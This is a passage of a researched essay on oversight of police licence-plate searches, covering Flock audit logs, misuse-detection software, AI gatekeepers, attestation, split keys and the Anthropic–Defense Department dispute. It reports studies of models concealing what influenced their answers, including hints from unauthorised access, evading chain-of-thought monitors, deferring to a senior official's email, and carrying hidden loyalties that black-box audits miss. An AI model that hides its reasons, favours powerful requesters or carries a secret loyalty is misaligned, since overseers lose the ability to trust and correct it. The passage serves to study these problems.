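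Sometimes both the search and the rule governing it are secret, as with the FISA Court's ruling of March 2026. Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, propose cryptographic audits for such cases. An agency would prove that its recorded actions agree with a ruling the public can't read. People would learn that the agency had obeyed the rule, but couldn't judge whether the rule was good.

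Like computing on encrypted data, these proofs suit the policy engine's exact comparisons better than the model's judgements. The gatekeeper could commit to the model's finding that a message described an emergency, and nobody could then change it. But proving that the model answered "yes" wouldn't show that the answer was correct.

### Is the model's explanation the real reason?

A language-model judge can write a clear explanation of each decision, but logging it as the reason is risky because it may leave out what influenced the decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

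Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got a similar result in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39%. One type of hint presented the answer as information the model had gained through unauthorised access. Claude disclosed using that information in 41% of cases, and R1 in 19%.

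These models are old, and current ones will have different rates. Models could also often answer the questions without working through them in writing. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when they need the written steps to solve the problem. A gatekeeper's explanation of how three overlapping warrants apply may therefore be fairly informative. Its explanation of why a short message sounded like an emergency deserves less trust, because the model may not have needed any written steps to decide.

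Suppose the model approves a request because it carries a captain's name, and then writes that the case file supports the search. The file may well support it, but the explanation is still misleading about why the model approved the request. People also give reasons that aren't their real ones, but a lawyer can question an officer about what he remembers. If someone questions the model a month later, it can only write a new explanation from the same log.

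Logging the rule and the facts is safer. Anyone with both documents can check a statement such as "The approval covers this plate on these two nights, and the request is for the same plate and nights." For a vague condition, the log can include the question put to the model, its answer and the sentence it cited from the officer's message or the case file. A reviewer can then judge whether that sentence justifies the search, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

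An auditor can test directly whether the captain's name influenced the model by running the request 50 times with the name and 50 times without it. If approvals fall from 48 to 10 without the name, the name made the difference, even if no explanation mentions it. The written explanations are still worth keeping because they contain factual claims. If the model wrote that the case file lists the plate and the file doesn't, the reviewer has a good reason to reopen the decision.

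### Who may see the log

A search log shows whom the police are interested in, so it needs protection too. 404 Media's *Flock Leaked Cops’ License Plate Searches via DuckDuckGo, Bing* reported in June 2026 that common search engines were showing officers' reasons for searches and sometimes the plates. Flock's system had included these details in the web addresses it created for searches. Freiberger's *Police License Plate Searches Leak Into Public Search Results* reports about 70 indexed addresses, all from 2024 and 2025.

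The poorly redacted logs that several police departments released exposed far more, because they included searches by thousands of other departments. When 404 Media published *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*, van Pelt's website had made searches of more than 2.3 million plates public. Have I Been Flocked? now covers 4.7 million plates and 312 million searches. OECD's *Flock AI Surveillance Data Leak Exposes Millions, Triggers Privacy Backlash* (2026) records that Santa Cruz ended its contract with Flock over concerns about unauthorised access and misuse.

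Personal details that officers type can make an exposure worse. Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* describes an entry from Houston police containing a person's name, date of birth, phone number and criminal history. Flock's system sent it to more than 3,000 agencies.

In June 2025, Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* promised that every search would stay permanently in the audit trail of each agency whose cameras it covered, and that the records would be open to commanders, elected officials and communities. According to Have I Been Flocked?, Flock let agencies remove the reason and case number from their public logs that October. In December, Flock also changed the logs that show an agency what outsiders have searched for on its cameras. Van Pelt reports that these logs no longer include plates, vehicle descriptions, officers' names or reasons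 in the officer's own words. Flock said this would protect officers and active investigations.

The columns in the full logs that could tip off suspects are also the ones outsiders need to find misuse. In *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, van Pelt looked up two Georgia officers in the collected logs after their arrest. One, a police chief, had searched for a single plate 411 times. The other, a sheriff's deputy, had searched for one plate 205 times over 124 days. Neither had been convicted when van Pelt wrote. Such a pattern is also easier to spot once someone has been charged.

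An agency's own log still contains the names and plates, so a supervisor can find a pattern like this, but that doesn't help much when the chief is the one searching. Another department whose cameras he used would now see his agency's name and an identification number for each search, but couldn't tell that one man was repeatedly looking up the same plate.

In Europe, Article 25 requires police to show their full logs to the data protection authority on request. Police may use the logs only for checking that processing is lawful, monitoring themselves, keeping the data secure and accurate, and criminal proceedings. Giving a regulator access protects suspects better than a public download does, but it works only if the authority asks for the logs and has the staff to read them.

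More people could check the log without learning anyone's name if it replaced each officer and each plate with a random label that stayed the same from one search to the next. Flock's public logs used to label officers this way, but van Pelt's website identified some of them, and Flock replaced the labels with "redacted". Issuing new labels every month would make identification harder. The police chief's 411 searches, spread over about eleven months, would still have shown up as about 37 a month by one officer for one plate, which is enough to justify a call to his agency.

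## Using software to find misuse in search records

A search log deters misuse only if officers expect someone to read it, and large systems produce far more entries than people can read. In the last six months of 2025, police searched the data from San Jose's 474 Flock cameras nearly 2.5 million times, according to a lawsuit quoted in Reason's *Georgia Has Arrested At Least 20 Officials* (2026). At ten seconds per search, reading that log would take about 7,000 hours, which is six months of full-time work for seven people. Checking each search against a case file would take longer.

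Software can pick out the entries that a person should review. It can flag searches that depart from normal behaviour, or look for a legitimate reason for each search and flag those that seem to have none.

### Flagging unusual searches

The software needs a baseline of normal use to find unusual behaviour. It might count each officer's searches per shift, searches outside working hours and searches for any single plate, then compare the counts with those of colleagues. If officers in a department seldom look up the same plate more than five times a month, one who looks up a plate 37 times in a month will be near the top of the list of unusual cases.

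Hospitals have a similar problem with staff who open the records of patients they aren't treating, and researchers tried statistical methods there years before Flock existed. In *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access*, Boxwala, Kim and colleagues (2011) tested whether software could identify suspicious access using 26 features extracted from two months of access logs and other hospital data. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* reports that tests on real logs are still rare and that researchers have paid little attention to practical matters such as setting a separate baseline for each role. Separate baselines would matter for police too, since an analyst in an intelligence centre may run more searches in a morning than a patrol officer does in a month.

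Flock's software looks for patterns such as repeated searches for one plate and searches by off-duty officers, according to FOX 13 News. Kantra (2026), in *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras*, also lists searches for the same plate under several case numbers. All of these can be innocent. A detective working on a kidnapping may look up one plate forty times in a night, and the plate of a suspect in six burglaries may properly appear under six case numbers. The case-number pattern should become more useful once case codes are compulsory. An officer tracking an ex-girlfriend will then have to reuse one number, which a reviewer can compare with the case file, or keep changing it, which creates the pattern the software looks for.

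As with a gatekeeper's refusals, most flags will concern honest officers if misuse is rare.

### Looking for a reason for each search

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) reasoned in *Explanation-Based Auditing* that a hospital's own database usually contains the reason somebody opened a patient's record. If Dr Dave opened Alice's record and Alice had an appointment with him, the appointment explains why he opened it.

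They defined an explanation as a chain of linked database entries leading from the patient to the employee who opened the record. A patient's appointment with another doctor explains why Dr Dave opened the record only if the database also links the two doctors, for example by showing that they work in the same department.

Software can find the common types of explanation by itself. It builds chains of links from the patient, adding one link at a time, and drops any chain that explains too few log entries, in this case under 1%. Extending a chain can never make it explain more entries, so the software doesn't need to check longer versions of the chains it drops. An administrator then reviews the types it has found.

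Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, in which 12,000 staff opened or changed the records of 124,000 patients about 4.5 million times. A few simple explanations covered 90% of these accesses. But most accesses were repeats, and one of the explanations was that the employee had opened the record before. Appointments, visits and documents explained only 11% of employees' first accesses to a record, partly because appointment records list the doctor but not the nurse.

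To fill that gap, they had software infer which staff work together by finding those who open the same records. The groups it found looked like real teams, including one for the cancer centre and one for psychiatric care. With these teams added, the method explained over 94% of all accesses on the test day. With more kinds of hospital record and longer chains, it explained 73% of first accesses.

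Adding connections also produces false explanations. Fabbri and LeFevre measured this by mixing real accesses with an equal number of fake ones, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. At one level of grouping, about 93% of the first accesses that the method explained were real. When they added laboratory, medication and radiology records, the figure fell to 66%. Random pairs are also an easy test, because a nosy employee usually looks up somebody they know, perhaps a colleague who is a patient on their own ward, and the records may well connect the two.

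A follow-up paper, *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2012), used patients' diagnoses to explain more accesses, leaving fewer for the compliance officer to review. A cancer diagnosis, for example, could explain why someone from the cancer centre opened a record.

For a licence plate search, the software would check whether the plate appears in a case file and whether the officer who ran the search is assigned to that case. A gatekeeper could check the same things before the search, but checking afterwards has one advantage, because an officer who got the plate from a witness will probably have filed a report by the time anybody reads the log.

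Police would have to drop the explanation that accounted for the most searches at the hospital, which was that an earlier search explained a later one. Under that rule, the Haines City officer's first lookup of his wife's car would have explained the other 716. A repeat search should count as explained only if the first search was explained and the case is still open.

Even a 94% success rate would leave about 150,000 of San Jose's 2.5 million searches unexplained, so a department would probably need both methods. It could first remove the explained searches, then rank the rest by how unusual they are. The table shows how each method would probably treat five searches. The Milwaukee case comes from court documents described by Scripps News. *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA, describes the case in Milton,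 Georgia.

| Search | Flagging unusual behaviour | Looking for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A Milwaukee officer looks up his partner's location 124 times | Flags it | Flags it, unless repeats count as explained |
| A Milton detective runs his wife's plate seven times | May miss it | Flags it if no case mentions the plate |
| A detective looks up a kidnapper's plate forty times in a night | Flags it wrongly | Clears it |
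| A patrol officer runs a witness's plate number once and never files a report | Ignores it | Flags it wrongly |
| A jealous officer looks up a former girlfriend who is a witness in his own case | May miss it | Clears it wrongly |

### Flock's Audit Assistance

Flock launched Audit Assistance in April 2026 at no extra charge. Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026), which reproduces the company's release, describes software that continuously monitors searches and shows administrators patterns outside "an agency's typical usage". This is the first of the two methods. Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, told Reason that little is publicly known about how the tool works.

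About a third of Flock's customers had turned it on by 13 August, when the company announced that every police customer must adopt it by the end of the year. Flock is also adding an automatic lockout. If an officer's searches meet "defined criteria for abnormal behavior", Langley writes, the software will suspend the officer's access until an administrator reviews the activity. Langley doesn't say what the criteria are.

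The lockout makes alerts harder to ignore, because a suspended officer will complain until somebody deals with the alert. It also makes false alarms more harmful. The detective chasing the kidnapper could lose access on the fortieth search, so an administrator has to be reachable at all hours. Some improper searches will always get through, because the software can't act until a pattern has formed.

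The best-documented success is in Bibb County, Georgia, where the authorities arrested three former sheriff's deputies on 10 August. CBS News' *3 Georgia deputies arrested after allegedly using Flock cameras to stalk people* reports that the cases were separate and that each involved someone the deputy had a personal relationship with at the time. All three are charged with stalking, violating their oath of office and unlawfully retaining plate data. Sheriff David Davis said the office began its internal audit after Flock alerted officials to possible irregularities, and according to Kantra he credited Audit Assistance. The software thus gave the office a reason to investigate, and people then established what had happened. *Bibb sheriff reducing number of deputies with Flock access* (Sheffield, 2026) reports that Davis has since reduced the number of deputies with access to Flock, which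 prevents some misuse without any need to detect it.

Savannah's police department fired six employees the same week and said it had learned of the misuse through the tool (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). Other Georgia cases followed audits, but it is unclear whether alerts prompted them. In July, state investigators arrested five officers in Albany after an audit by their department (AJC, 2026, *More Georgia officers arrested for Flock camera misuse, officials say*). They also arrested a former officer in Polk County over searches made in 2024 and 2025 (Croft, 2026, *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*). If those allegations are true, the evidence had been in the log for a year or more before anyone acted on it.

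A department can leave the tool off until the deadline, which was still the end of the year in the version of Langley's announcement on Flock's website in November. Langley doesn't say whether an administrator will be able to disable the tool or make it less sensitive after that. Security Management, a trade magazine, points out that many of the August changes will work only if customers enforce them. An administrator could keep the tool running but restore every suspended account without investigating.

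CBS News' *3 deputies, Georgia corrections special agent arrested for alleged misuse* reports that the Georgia authorities arrested three more deputies and a senior prison investigator in early September, but doesn't mention whether the tool had flagged them. Senator Josh Hawley has opened an investigation into Flock over what he calls a "woeful lack of safeguards", and the company has cut about one job in six, according to The Blaze's *Flock slashes 1 in 6 jobs* (2026).

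### Estimating how much misuse remains hidden

Flock Safety presents the arrests as proof that its tool works. *Flock's Audit Assistance Tool Identifies Misuse Across Multiple Cases* (2026) says the tool has helped several agencies find misuse that might otherwise have gone undetected, which is probably true given how old some of the misuse was.

The ACLU objects that arrests can't show how much the tool misses. Without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether it catches 95% of them or 5%. If it had caught 100 officers, the total would be about 105 in the first case and 2,000 in the second. The ACLU wants an independent evaluation. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) describes the Institute for Justice's catalogue of more than 100 incidents of plate reader abuse, but the catalogue includes only discovered cases, so it can't be used to work out how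 many the tool misses.

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count fish in a lake, and their solution could work here. Two teams audit the same officers over the same period without sharing their findings. Suppose the first team confirms 40 misusers, the second confirms 30, and 12 people are on both lists. The first team therefore found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it was equally good at finding everyone else, its 40 cases are 40% of the total:

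> 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different people, so about 42 misusers remain unidentified. If one of the teams only followed up the software's alerts, the calculation would also give the share of misusers those alerts catch, which is the figure the ACLU wants.

The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the small number of people who appear on both lists. With 9 people on both lists, it would be 133, and with 15 it would be 80. False accusations also distort it. If 10 of the 40 people the first team accused had done nothing wrong, and the second team hadn't accused them, the correct calculation would be 30 × 30 / 12, or 75.

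A more serious problem is that the two audits may not be independent. Suppose there are 200 misusers. Half search for the same plate night after night, and half search once or twice under a plausible case number. If both teams look for repeated searches, they will find only people from the first group. One team could easily find 40 people and the other 30, with 12 in common. They would then estimate the total at 100, with no sign that another 100 exist. Dependence can also push the estimate up. If one team concentrates on night shifts and the other on day shifts, they will find few of the same people. With lists of the same size but only 4 names in common, the estimate would be 300.

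The teams should therefore use different methods to choose whom to investigate. One could follow the software's alerts while the other picks officers at random and checks all their searches against the case files. Random selection doesn't favour flagrant offenders, which removes much of the bias. It takes a lot of work, though, because most of the officers will have done nothing wrong. It also can't help with the jealous officer whose former girlfriend is a real witness, since neither team would recognise that search as misuse.

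### When improper searches look normal

An officer who knows which patterns the software flags can avoid them by searching only on duty and only a few times a month, or by borrowing someone else's login. A federal immigration agent ran nearly 1,000 searches in six states with the login of his wife, a Savannah police officer, according to DeFlock The USA. Software that profiles each account might notice a sudden change when someone else starts using it, but if the sharing began early enough, the husband's searches would be part of the account's normal pattern.

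Simple checks can catch some misuse. Croft reports that a former employee of the Effingham County Sheriff's Office allegedly used its system more than 60 times in three weeks after leaving. Comparing the list of accounts with the payroll would have stopped him on the first day of his new job.

An agency's own baseline doesn't help if the whole agency searches improperly. The analysts who ran San Francisco's improper searches did so routinely, so software trained on their logs would have treated such searches as typical. The same could happen in a squad whose members all look up the people they are dating. Comparing each squad with similar ones elsewhere would help, as would fixed rules that apply no matter how common the behaviour is.

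Looking for explanations is less vulnerable to this, because a search with no connection to a case stays unexplained even if everyone makes such searches. But the inferred teams are a weak point. If several officers keep looking up the same woman, software like Fabbri and LeFevre's may group them as a team and count one officer's case as a reason for the others' searches.

Alerts also go to the officer's own agency. Soyfer calls this leaving the police to police themselves, and notes that the police department is Flock's customer. In a small force, the administrator who reviews an alert may be the flagged officer or a friend of that officer. Even an honest review can be weak. When the City of Austin, Texas, examined its police department's plate reader audits, it found that the department could improve how it reviewed officers' compliance, even though its audits are more frequent than those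 of similar departments.

### Searches by other agencies

Bluffton, a South Carolina town with about fifty license plate readers, has unusually good local controls. Civilians audit its officers' searches every quarter, and software flags irregular ones for supervisors. DeFlock The USA points out that the audits and the software cover only Bluffton's own accounts, although thousands of outside agencies can search data from the town's cameras.

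DeFlock The USA analysed the records of one rural county in North Carolina to show how often outside agencies searched its cameras. In five months, 4,129 agencies ran 6,389,309 searches that reached the county's cameras. Police in Houston, more than 1,200 miles away, ran 327,222 of them. The site campaigns against the cameras, but its counts come from a log that the sheriff's office released. However, in a sample of 300,000 of the searches, 84.4% went to more than a thousand camera networks at once, so most of the officers probably had no particular interest in the county.

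Large numbers of improper searches can go unnoticed. Mountain View, California, found about 600,000 unauthorised searches by more than 250 outside agencies over more than a year, according to Berkeley's Police Accountability Board (2026).

A city would have little data for running its own anomaly detection on outside searches, because Flock's logs of them no longer include plates or officers' names. It also can't see other departments' case files, so it can't look for explanations of unusual searches.

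Because Flock runs the network, it could check all agencies' searches together. It could then compare whole departments and catch a squad whose unusual searches look normal within its own department. But the cities would depend on the company to report misuse by its own customers. Alternatively, if the logs identified each officer and plate by a random label that changed monthly, Bluffton's software could spot an outside officer who looked up one plate forty times. The town could then ask that officer's department to check the case file.

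## Who controls the gatekeeper

The controls described so far mostly deal with officers who break their own agency's rules. Sometimes the agency itself wants a search that the law forbids. The gatekeeper then has to refuse the people who own its computers, pay its vendor and appoint its administrators.

It can constrain them only if four conditions hold:

1. The AI applies the access rule as written.
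2. Nobody can quietly change the rule, the model or the override.
3. There is no other route to the data.
4. Outsiders can verify the other three conditions.

An agency that can edit the rule or buy the same data elsewhere can get around the gatekeeper's refusal. Verification matters because, even if an honest agency met the other conditions without anyone checking, it could stop at any time and nobody outside would know.

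### Applying the rule as written

Current models don't reliably meet this condition when a request is ambiguous. Their errors would free an agency from its limits if they were predictable. For example, if a model gives way to senior officials, much as GPT-5.5 obeyed the vice-president's email, the people the gatekeeper is supposed to restrain can approve their own searches. Occasional random errors wouldn't have this effect, because the agency couldn't choose which improper searches got through.

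Even a model that never made a mistake would achieve little by enforcing a loose rule. If the rule allows searches for "any lawful purpose", and the agency's own lawyers decide what is lawful, the gatekeeper will seldom have grounds to refuse a search.

### Changes nobody notices

Someone who can edit the policy engine's rules doesn't need to fool it. Suppose an administrator adds "event security" to the list of permitted purposes. Officers could then look up the cars parked near a protest, and the log would show every search as compliant. To prevent this, the gatekeeper could publish each rule change a week before it takes effect and let only a court shorten the wait.

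A rule that refers to "applicable directives" can also change without anyone modifying the gatekeeper, if the government rewrites the directives. On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration replaced the previous government's memorandum on AI in national security with a new one. The new memorandum requires respect for civil liberties but doesn't specify how agencies should ensure it, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. A gatekeeper should therefore store the text of the rule it applies and treat a new directive as a proposed edit to that text.

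Replacing the model can change thousands of decisions at once. Anthropic supplies its Claude models to US defence agencies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a model doesn't change after delivery, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To update it, the company has to train a new model, which the Defense Department and its cloud providers test before approving it for use.

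This prevents the developer from quietly changing the model, but the department could still quietly switch to another supplier's model or give the same one new instructions. Outside reviewers could compare the old and new versions on 10,000 stored requests. If the results differed on 150 of them, a lawyer could read those in a day at three minutes each. But a change that affects only one request in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of showing up in that sample.

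That weakness is serious if someone has deliberately trained the model to favour a person or group. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave small models a hidden loyalty and found that outside testing rarely detected it. A gatekeeper with such a loyalty could treat everyone else correctly for years. Leaving the final decision to fixed code would limit the damage.

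An override should cover one request and then expire, because an administrator who leaves the emergency setting on for a month has in effect changed the rule. The gatekeeper could end every override after a few hours, cap the number of records it opens, and notify somebody outside the agency as soon as it begins. These measures would not delay a detective investigating a kidnapping, but an official who wanted to search for political opponents would know that an outsider had been notified of the override.

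### Routes around the gatekeeper

The most direct way around the gatekeeper is through the database itself, because an administrator who can copy its files or restore a backup doesn't need the gatekeeper's permission. Encryption can prevent this for new data. Each camera would encrypt its sightings as it recorded them, and only the gatekeeper could decrypt them, so a stolen copy would be unreadable. For older data, the agency would have to encrypt the store and delete every earlier copy, but nobody can prove that no copy survives.

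Another route is to buy equivalent data. Commercial brokers sell location histories collected by phone apps, browsing records and other data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over seven days of location data. *Chatrie v. United States* extended this requirement to much shorter periods in June 2026. Just Security reports that agencies read *Carpenter* as covering only compelled disclosure, and so buy location data without a warrant. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026), published before *Chatrie*, no court had addressed whether buying the data is more permissible than compelling its disclosure.

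The purchases appear to be large. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed in March 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' data for law enforcement.

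Suppose a federal agent asks for a month of the grey pickup's sightings and the gatekeeper cuts the request to two nights. If the agent's office subscribes to a data broker, the agent may still be able to get a month of the driver's phone locations, which reveal more than the cameras would have. Leaving names out of the purchased data offers little protection, because Just Security cites studies in which language models identified people from what they had written. A strict gatekeeper could encourage agencies to buy more data from brokers.

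Gatekeeper software can't control the data an agency buys unless somebody requires the agency to put that data behind the gatekeeper too. A 2024 policy framework for intelligence agencies leaves each agency to judge how sensitive its purchased data is and which controls to apply. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in March 2026, would go further by requiring a warrant for Americans' location data whether an agency compels, buys or receives it. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill but points out that companies could still volunteer other kinds of data without a warrant.

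### What outsiders can verify

An agency can publish its access rules and the gatekeeper's code, but outsiders also need to know that its computers are running them. Remote attestation provides evidence of this:

1. An auditor sends the gatekeeper's computer a new random number.
2. A protected part of the chip calculates a hash of the software that the computer has loaded, including the rules and the model file.
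3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that its maker can vouch for.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved version.

The random number stops the agency from replaying an answer that it saved before changing the software.

Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is good. Software that allows police to track journalists produces just as valid a proof as software that forbids it. The proof also covers only the computer that produced it, and the agency may have a copy of the data on another computer. Anyone who obtained the chip maker's signing keys, or could order the maker to use them, could create false proofs. Researchers have also extracted secret keys from commercial chips used for attestation.

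The hash in the signature identifies a compiled program, but people read source code. To connect the two, developers set up reproducible builds, so that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file. A university could then compile the code itself and compare the resulting file's hash with the one the chip signed. If they match, the running program came from the published code.

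This doesn't work as well for the language model. Retraining a large model would be very expensive and probably wouldn't produce an identical file. Attestation can still show that the police are using the same model file that independent testers examined, but the assurance this provides depends on the quality of their tests.

If the access rule is secret, the agency can give the full text to a court and publish only its hash. The public would then learn when the rule changed, but not what it permits. The hardest condition to verify is that nobody can reach the data without going through the gatekeeper. A signature can't prove that an agency has no copy in another building and no contract with a data broker, so somebody has to inspect the agency and its spending. Tamper-evident logs can help show whether the database answered requests that the gatekeeper never approved.

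### Two keys out of three

Split keys are meant to prevent any one institution from unlocking the data alone. Suppose the data can be unlocked only with a secret number, and the agency, a court and the vendor each hold a share of it. Any two of them can combine their shares to recover the number, but one share is useless on its own.

The method works because two points determine a straight line. If the secret is 7, software picks a random slope, such as 3, and draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at every step. The agency receives the line's height after one step, which is 10, the court receives the height after two steps, 13, and the vendor receives the height after three, 16. Together, the agency and the court can work out that the line rises by 3 at each step, then subtract 3 from 10 to get 7. The agency alone knows only that the line reaches 10 after one step, and a line from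 any starting number could do that with the right slope. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the secret.

| Pair | What the two can do together | How they might misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and court | Open data under an ordinary warrant | The judge approves requests without reading them |
| Agency and vendor | Open the same data with no judge involved | The vendor agrees to everything to keep its customer |
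| Court and vendor | Open data without the agency, for instance to investigate it | They expose an investigation that the agency had good reason to protect |

A two-of-three split therefore doesn't guarantee that a court takes part. Replacing the vendor with an independent commission would make collusion with the agency less likely, but the commission and the agency could still act without the judge.

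If the law requires a court's approval, the agency and the court should each hold a share that is always necessary. But losing either share would lock everybody out. The court's share could be split again among three judges, any two of whom could use it, so that a judge's holiday or a broken device wouldn't block an urgent search.

Someone also has to combine the shares. If the agency's server does it, the server can keep the key and open the data alone from then on. The holders should release their shares only to a gatekeeper whose software they have checked by attestation, and each case should have its own key. The same arrangement can protect the rules if the gatekeeper rejects any new rule or model that the agency and the court haven't both signed.

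The signatures prove that both consented, but not that the judge thought about it. The Utah judges took a median of three minutes per warrant, which suggests that many wouldn't think for long.

### Choosing who holds control

| Holder | Reason to trust it with control | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | It knows its cases and has staff on duty at night | It is the institution the gatekeeper should constrain |
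| The vendor | It can repair faults quickly | The agency is its customer |
| A court | It has legal authority to settle what a rule means | It is slow, and often hears only the agency's side |
| An independent body | It has no cases to win and nothing to sell | The government may control its budget and appointments |
| The AI developer | It knows the model best and can decline to supply it | Nobody elected it, and the agency can change supplier |

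None of the five is a good choice for sole control, but they don't all need the same powers. The agency could run the gatekeeper from day to day and start emergency overrides. A court could co-sign changes to the rules, and an independent body could test new models and check the attestations. The vendor would supply repairs, which would take effect only after the others signed them.

The AI developer's role is the most disputed, and a conflict in 2026 tested how much a developer can restrain a government.

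### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Defense Department

Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic's chief executive refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported lawful foreign intelligence work, but argued that where mass domestic surveillance is legal, it is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. His main example was purchased data, which AI can assemble into a picture of anyone's life.

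The analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans seems to have been central to the dispute between the department and Anthropic. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, cites a New York Times report that the department wanted Anthropic to allow it. Scott, who works for EPIC, also cites a New Yorker story suggesting that Anthropic accepted the use of its AI on Section 702 data. If so, the company's limit didn't cover the searches that the FISA Court has struggled to control.

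Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, a senior official, said in a court declaration that the company's proposal would have required the department to call Anthropic in real time for an exception. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) answered that no private company should take part in operational decisions and that Anthropic's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other restriction on operations. Still, the department's worry is understandable, because whoever can grant exceptions to a limit during an operation has some control over it.

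In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded it from defence work. Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the Washington case, as the majority read it, doesn't require a hostile motive. The department's reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation was enough. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

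Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse thought it would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Anthropic still works for civilian agencies, and *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (Business Today) describes a wider agreement with them in October.

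Anthropic's limits were a weak control even before the department rejected them, because they existed only in the contract. The company couldn't see what the department asked Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits. Software on the department's version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. When the company refused to give up its limits, the department turned to other suppliers. By May, the department had announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use".

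One of the eight was OpenAI, which says it kept more technical control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a service that runs only in the cloud, with safety software that the company operates and updates itself. OpenAI says this lets it check independently whether the department respects its limits, and that it could end the contract if the department broke them. Under wording added on 2 March, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", which includes deliberate tracking with purchased data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, won't use the service without a new agreement.

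As written, the revised wording covers data obtained through brokers better than the original did, but "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for argument. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* raises the question of how those words apply when a large dataset includes Americans incidentally. An analyst could search such data for a foreign suspect and receive details of hundreds of Americans whom nobody set out to monitor.

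OpenAI also says the contract preserves today's surveillance standards even if the government later changes its laws or policies. The clauses it has published give a date for the directive on autonomous weapons but refer only to "applicable" directives on intelligence, so the department could argue that later versions apply.

Outsiders can't settle questions about who controls the gatekeeper, because they can't tell which contract text is in force. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, released after a lawsuit, containing a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A gatekeeper built to that specification would be nearly useless. OpenAI says it rejected that wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew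 that confirmation hours later. OpenAI may well be right, but the public can't check.

The appeals court's majority was troubled that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A company that trained its own surveillance limits into a gatekeeper could also be labelled a supply chain risk, even if its motives were good. It would be much harder to describe the limits as a supplier's interference if they came from a statute or a court order and the agency had agreed to install them.

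### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that the law should limit what AI agents do. They focus on agents that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts, and could therefore break the law as competently. As summarized in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), such agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they work for. This proposal is based on the ordinary law of agency, under which an employee who breaks the law on an employer's behalf remains responsible for it.

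An official who wants an unlawful search today usually needs an analyst to run it, and the analyst can refuse, resign or tell an inspector. If obedient software replaces the analyst, the official no longer needs anyone's cooperation. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before giving AI agents government power, people should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it.

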